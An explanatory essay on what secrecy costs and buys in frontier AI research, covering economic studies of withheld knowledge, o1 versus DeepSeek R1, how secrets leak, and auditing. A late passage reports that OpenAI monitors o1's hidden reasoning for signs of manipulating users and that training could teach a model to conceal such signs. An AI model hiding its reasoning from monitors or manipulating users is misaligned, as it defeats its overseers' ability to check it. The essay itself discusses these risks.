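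That system would still be narrow, because the reported rules cover only cryptography. Much of what is known about them comes from two unnamed people. The NSA failed to get a similar law in the 1970s, when it faced a few dozen academics with little money. It now faces some of the world's richest companies. Soghoian told Reuters there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and these companies' foreign competitors can do the same research.

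The other reading is that companies use national security to justify secrets they would keep anyway. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic presented this as a danger to national security, which it may have been, since a copied model can lack the original's safeguards. But the copying also threatened Anthropic's business, and a company in that position has a strong incentive to emphasise the danger to the country when it asks the government for help.

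This second reading better explains the secrecy around training methods. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already withholding them before any official is known to have asked, and they would probably continue if officials lost interest. Security arguments make the secrecy easier to defend, especially against people who want the law to require more disclosure.

Commercial self-interest doesn't explain the cryptography episode well. The companies make most of their money from models, not from attacks on codes, and publishing a famous result would have brought them prestige. Reuters' sources said that the pause frustrated AI researchers and cryptographers, and the joint statement argued for more research. A clearance requirement might eventually help large labs by keeping smaller ones out of the field, but there is no sign that the large labs asked for it.

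The distinction between the two kinds of secret may not last. The models that found the weaknesses are general-purpose, so the methods that make a model good at mathematics may also make it good at breaking codes. If the NSA decided those methods were sensitive too, it would be asking the labs to protect their own most valuable commercial secrets, and most labs would have little reason to refuse.

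## What secrecy costs and what it buys

Nobody can count the research that secrecy prevents, because it never happens. People also tend to hide their most important inventions, so comparing secret inventions with published ones doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. Economists have therefore looked for cases where something unrelated to an idea's importance, such as the end of a war, determined when others could use it. These cases give a rough estimate of what is lost. The main benefit of secrecy is that it delays others, and this delay is easier to date, though its value is harder to estimate.

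### Research that never followed

In 1999 the private company Celera began sequencing the human genome in competition with the public Human Genome Project, which posted new data online within a day. Celera published a draft in 2001 but used contracts to restrict commercial use of the genes that only it had sequenced. Its control of each gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene too, in 2002 or 2003.

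Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, first compared 1,682 Celera genes with other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. About 3 percent of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others. But the public project had targeted some medically promising genes first, so Celera's may have been less interesting to begin with.

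Williams dealt with this in two ways. The first method followed the same gene over time. While Celera controlled a gene, scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers a year on it, a drop equal to roughly 45 percent of the average. The second compared Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003, which had attracted similar interest beforehand. The extra year of control seems to have left knowledge of the later group about a year behind, and that group had not caught up by the end of the decade. Overall, Williams estimated that Celera's control reduced later research and products by 20 to 30 percent.

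Anyone could look at Celera's gene data, and academics could use it freely for non-commercial work, so the loss came from restrictions on use rather than from secrecy. The closest parallel in AI is a model that people can use through a website but can't copy or adapt. A training method that nobody outside the company has seen should be even harder to build on.

Celera's defenders could argue that the company sped up the sequencing of the whole genome. After it entered the race, the public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003. Frontier labs can similarly argue that investors would not have funded their methods without the prospect of keeping them secret. Legal ownership also does not always suppress later work. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that gene patents had no important effect on such work on average. It isn't clear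 why the patents did less harm than Celera's contracts.

US patent applications from the Second World War can be used to test the effects of real concealment. The US Patent Office ordered about 11,200 applications, roughly one in 25, to be kept secret, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. It lifted almost all of the orders at once on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months.

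In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) compared secret patents with ordinary ones of the same type and year. Among inventors without wartime research contracts, patents that were kept secret longer were less likely to be cited later. Relative to ordinary patents, these inventors' secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to get a later citation than those from 1940, which had been secret for longer. The missing citations would mostly have come from inventions made three or four years later. After that the difference faded, so inventors eventually picked up the ideas. Gross calls the gap a "lost generation" of inventions.

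Products based on secret patents also appeared later. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in them, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups.

The total harm from secrecy is still unknown. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so any damage to invention as a whole may have been limited.

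### Inventors who leave the field

Secrecy orders also changed what companies worked on. Gross found that companies whose wartime applications in a field were all ordered secret were about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than companies with hardly any secret applications. The effect was still visible in the late 1950s. For companies with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the difference was 67 points, though some of them may already have been moving out of those fields in the late 1930s. Large companies showed no clear effect.

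A company could stop patenting and keep inventing in private. Gross thinks this is less likely, because large companies, which can rely on trade secrets more easily, should then have reacted more than small ones.

We can infer little from this result about a lab that keeps its own training method secret, because the lab can still sell the model, whereas a wartime inventor under a secrecy order got no patent and could not sell the invention openly. The result is more relevant to the NSA's reported plans for cryptography research with AI. If every significant finding had to go to the agency first, small companies might give up the subject and leave it to a few large ones with government contracts.

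### Losing the best research

Secrecy at frontier labs mainly affects a few very valuable results, so it matters whether such results are worth more to other researchers than ordinary papers. The First World War provides some evidence because it split scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Journals arrived late, international conferences collapsed, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted those from the Central camp.

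*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) estimates that the share of citations going to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85 percent, relative to work done at home. Citations to the other camp's prewar papers did not fall in the same way, so scientists were probably missing the new papers rather than snubbing the people who wrote them.

They then compared scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists published about 30 percent fewer papers a year, relative to the biologists. Scientists who had depended on the top 1 percent of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3 or 5 percent.

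A world war disrupts science in many other ways, so Iaria and colleagues allowed for changes that affected a whole field or camp. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that the scientists who lost access to foreign research had not died in greater numbers. Leaving out chemists, who did the most weapons work, made little difference to the results.

If AI research works similarly, a lab could publish hundreds of papers and still do considerable harm by withholding its best few. But university researchers today have lost much less than scientists did in 1914. They can read one another's papers and the Chinese labs' reports, and use closed models in their research. An estimated loss of 30 percent is therefore probably too high for the field as a whole, though it may not be for people who study how to train very large models. The loss is also one-sided, because the labs can still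 read everything the universities publish.

### How long o1's lead lasted

Wartime secrecy seems to have worked. Gross found that new technical words from secret patents did not become noticeably more common in books and other patents until 1945. Frontier labs have had much less success keeping their capabilities to themselves.

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It solved an average of 74 percent of the problems on AIME, a competition for strong American school mathematicians, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains in general terms that the company used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to improve the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Results kept improving with more training and more time spent reasoning.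 OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm or the data.

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought and showed users a summary instead. One of its reasons was "competitive advantage", which Simon Willison took to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on o1's reasoning.

On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1, according to Live Science's *Chinese researchers just built an open-source rival to ChatGPT in 2 months* (2025). R1 solved 79.8 percent of the same AIME problems. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, so the two models were roughly level. DeepSeek released R1's weights and explained the method.

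The core of the method, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is simple. The researchers first trained a version called R1-Zero, which wrote 16 answers to each question. A program checked whether each answer was right and in the required format, and gave it a reward. The researchers then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. Right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones. Nobody showed R1-Zero how to reason, but its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training.

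The 130 days are only a rough measure of how long the secret lasted. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before it announced o1, so its real lead was longer. DeepSeek also had a head start, because its researchers had already described the scoring technique in a 2024 paper. No one outside OpenAI knows whether the two methods are the same, so OpenAI's may still be secret even though DeepSeek matched what o1 could do.

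OpenAI's announcement probably helped, because every rival learned from it that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked. The experiments were also cheap by the industry's standards. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reprinted from Nature, puts the cost of turning DeepSeek's existing model into R1 at $294,000, on top of the about $6 million spent on that model.

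OpenAI published GPT-3's size and training settings in 2020, but comparable models with open weights took about two years to appear. A published method can take longer to reproduce than a secret one if few people have the money and skill to use it.

More recent evidence also suggests a gap of months. DeepSeek estimated in 2026 that V4 trailed the best closed models by three to six months on reasoning tests. DeepSeek has some reason to understate the gap, and its comparison leaves out models that the leading labs have not released, such as those that found the cryptographic weaknesses. The gap between open models and the best ones in existence is therefore probably larger. Secrecy doesn't explain all of it, because the American labs also have more chips.

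### How secrets get out

| Route | What gets out | What can slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who change employers | The method, including which experiments failed | Pay, confidentiality agreements, separate teams |
| The model's answers | Some of the model's skill, but not the method | Hiding its reasoning, closing suspicious accounts |
| Theft | Files, code or weights | Computer security, limits on who has access |
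| Independent discovery | A method that works, possibly a different one | Very little |

People carry the most useful knowledge. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast with OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen, describes a lab of 500 people facing "constant recruiting raids". If a tenth left each year, 50 people would take what they know to other companies. Some ideas spread without anyone changing jobs. A former OpenAI researcher said breakthroughs tend to spread informally, which is easier when labs are close together.

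A model can learn a great deal from another model's answers. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's answers, and in its tests one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on every benchmark. A rival could do the same with a closed model by collecting its answers a few at a time.

In January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this to OpenAI, but he gave no details (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model included many answers written by those models. Once customers post a model's answers online, anyone who collects web pages for training may copy the model a little without meaning to.

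Theft is the hardest route to measure, because a skilled thief leaves no trace and a company may not report what it finds. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. Such files could help a rival build data centres but, unlike stolen model weights, would not give it a finished model.

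Security can reduce what a lab loses through its staff, its models' answers and theft, but it can't prevent others from making the same discoveries independently. The most a lab can do about that is avoid announcing what works. Even silence can reveal a secret, as it did when Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing.

### Delaying rivals and delaying attackers

A delay of a few months can be worth a lot to a company but little to the public. If OpenAI's lead in reasoning models had earned it an extra $5 million a day (an invented figure), the company would have made an extra $650 million in 130 days. The public benefits only if the delay keeps something dangerous from people who would misuse it, and if someone uses the time to prepare.

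Hiding o1's method did not keep criminals from using the model, since ChatGPT users could try an early version on the day of the announcement. The secrecy delayed only the arrival of DeepSeek's R1, a similar model whose safeguards people could remove. The company's researchers warn that anyone can retrain a public model in ways that weaken its protections, and that better reasoning can make a dangerous answer, such as a plan for making explosives, more practical.

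Most attackers can't afford to train a model like R1, so they had to wait for someone to release the weights, which DeepSeek chose to do. If DeepSeek had kept R1 closed, OpenAI's technical lead would have ended just as soon, but attackers would have waited longer. A government with plenty of chips, by contrast, could use a leaked method as well as any company could.

Secrecy also delays weaker groups more than strong ones. A researcher who studied the imitators of GPT-3 estimated that publishing its training code would have saved the volunteers at EleutherAI about two months, but Meta only about two weeks. Hiding code therefore does little to hold back a lab's main competitors and more to hold back small groups, including universities and non-profits that want to study the model.

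How much the public gains from a delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. Four months is enough to fix many software flaws, but not to protect people from voice cloning.

### What outsiders can't check

Publication lets other people find mistakes. What they can find depends on what the company has released.

| What outsiders have | What they can test | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
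| Answers through a website or an API | How the model behaves on their own questions | Whether it had seen a test's questions in training |
| Weights | How the model works inside, and how easily retraining removes its safeguards | What text it learned from |
| A full account of the method | Whether the same steps work elsewhere | Whether the company followed them exactly |
| Training data | Whether it contains test questions, private information or copyrighted books | How the company used it, unless the method is public too |

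The dispute over whether DeepSeek's R1 copied OpenAI's answers shows why publishing the method matters. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. Referees asked about the copying and got DeepSeek to clarify what kinds of data it had used, but they had to rely on the company's word because it did not publish the data. Other labs could still try the published method. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure that R1 had not learned from OpenAI's examples, but he thought the other labs' results suggested that DeepSeek had not needed them.

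Nobody could check o1 this way. Willison, who builds software on such models, wrote that hiding the reasoning behind an answer "feels like a big step backwards".

Open methods also make up for some of the research lost to secrecy. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Nature that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". That is an impression rather than a count, but it fits what happened when Celera's genes became free.

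A lab can instead let selected outsiders examine its work in private. From 2028, Illinois will require audits, which can work well for the narrow task of checking whether a company followed its own safety rules. A lab can also let testers use a model before its release, as Anthropic did when it gave the UK's AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos Preview.

These arrangements can catch some dangers without publication, but they are a poor replacement for open criticism because the company or the government chooses who takes part and what they may say afterwards. Readers have to trust the auditor as well as the company. A few testers will also miss things that a larger group would notice. By comparison, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times by September 2025.

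Private access to secret work may preserve more follow-on research than one would expect. Gross found no loss of later citations for secret patents held by companies with government research contracts. These companies could ask permission to show a secret invention to people they vouched for, especially military suppliers. They also had a government customer and worked in a coordinated programme, so sharing may not fully explain the result. Still, the finding suggests that an access programme is more useful if researchers can build on what they see.

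### Whether delay buys time for safety

People who think AI is advancing too fast may see a fall of 20 or 30 percent in follow-on research as partly a benefit. If labs withhold their methods, each has to repeat experiments that others have already done, and all of them may progress more slowly. That would leave more time to learn how to control very capable models before anyone builds them.

Outsiders also do safety research, and secrecy can slow them down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the labs produce 10 units of safety research a month and outsiders produce 20, and that under open publication a dangerous capability would arrive in 12 months. Together they would produce 360 units before then. If secrecy delays the capability by four months but cuts the outsiders' output by 30 percent, the total rises to 384. If it cuts their output by 40 percent, the total is 352, less than under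 open publication. Secrecy looks better if the labs do most of the useful safety research themselves, or if they publish that research and keep only their other work secret.

OpenAI gave a more specific safety reason for hiding o1's reasoning. It wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating a user. Training the model to keep its reasoning acceptable could teach it to conceal such signs, so OpenAI left the reasoning unpolished and hid it from users. This is a plausible reason to hide the text from the public, but it doesn't require hiding it from independent safety researchers or keeping the training method secret.

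The argument that secrecy gains time also depends on whom it delays. A lab's secrecy mostly slows its followers, while the lab can continue at full speed. If the leader is the first to build something dangerous, a four-month lead helps only if it uses those months for safety work. It may be reluctant to do so when it can't tell how far behind its rivals are, and their secrecy makes that harder.
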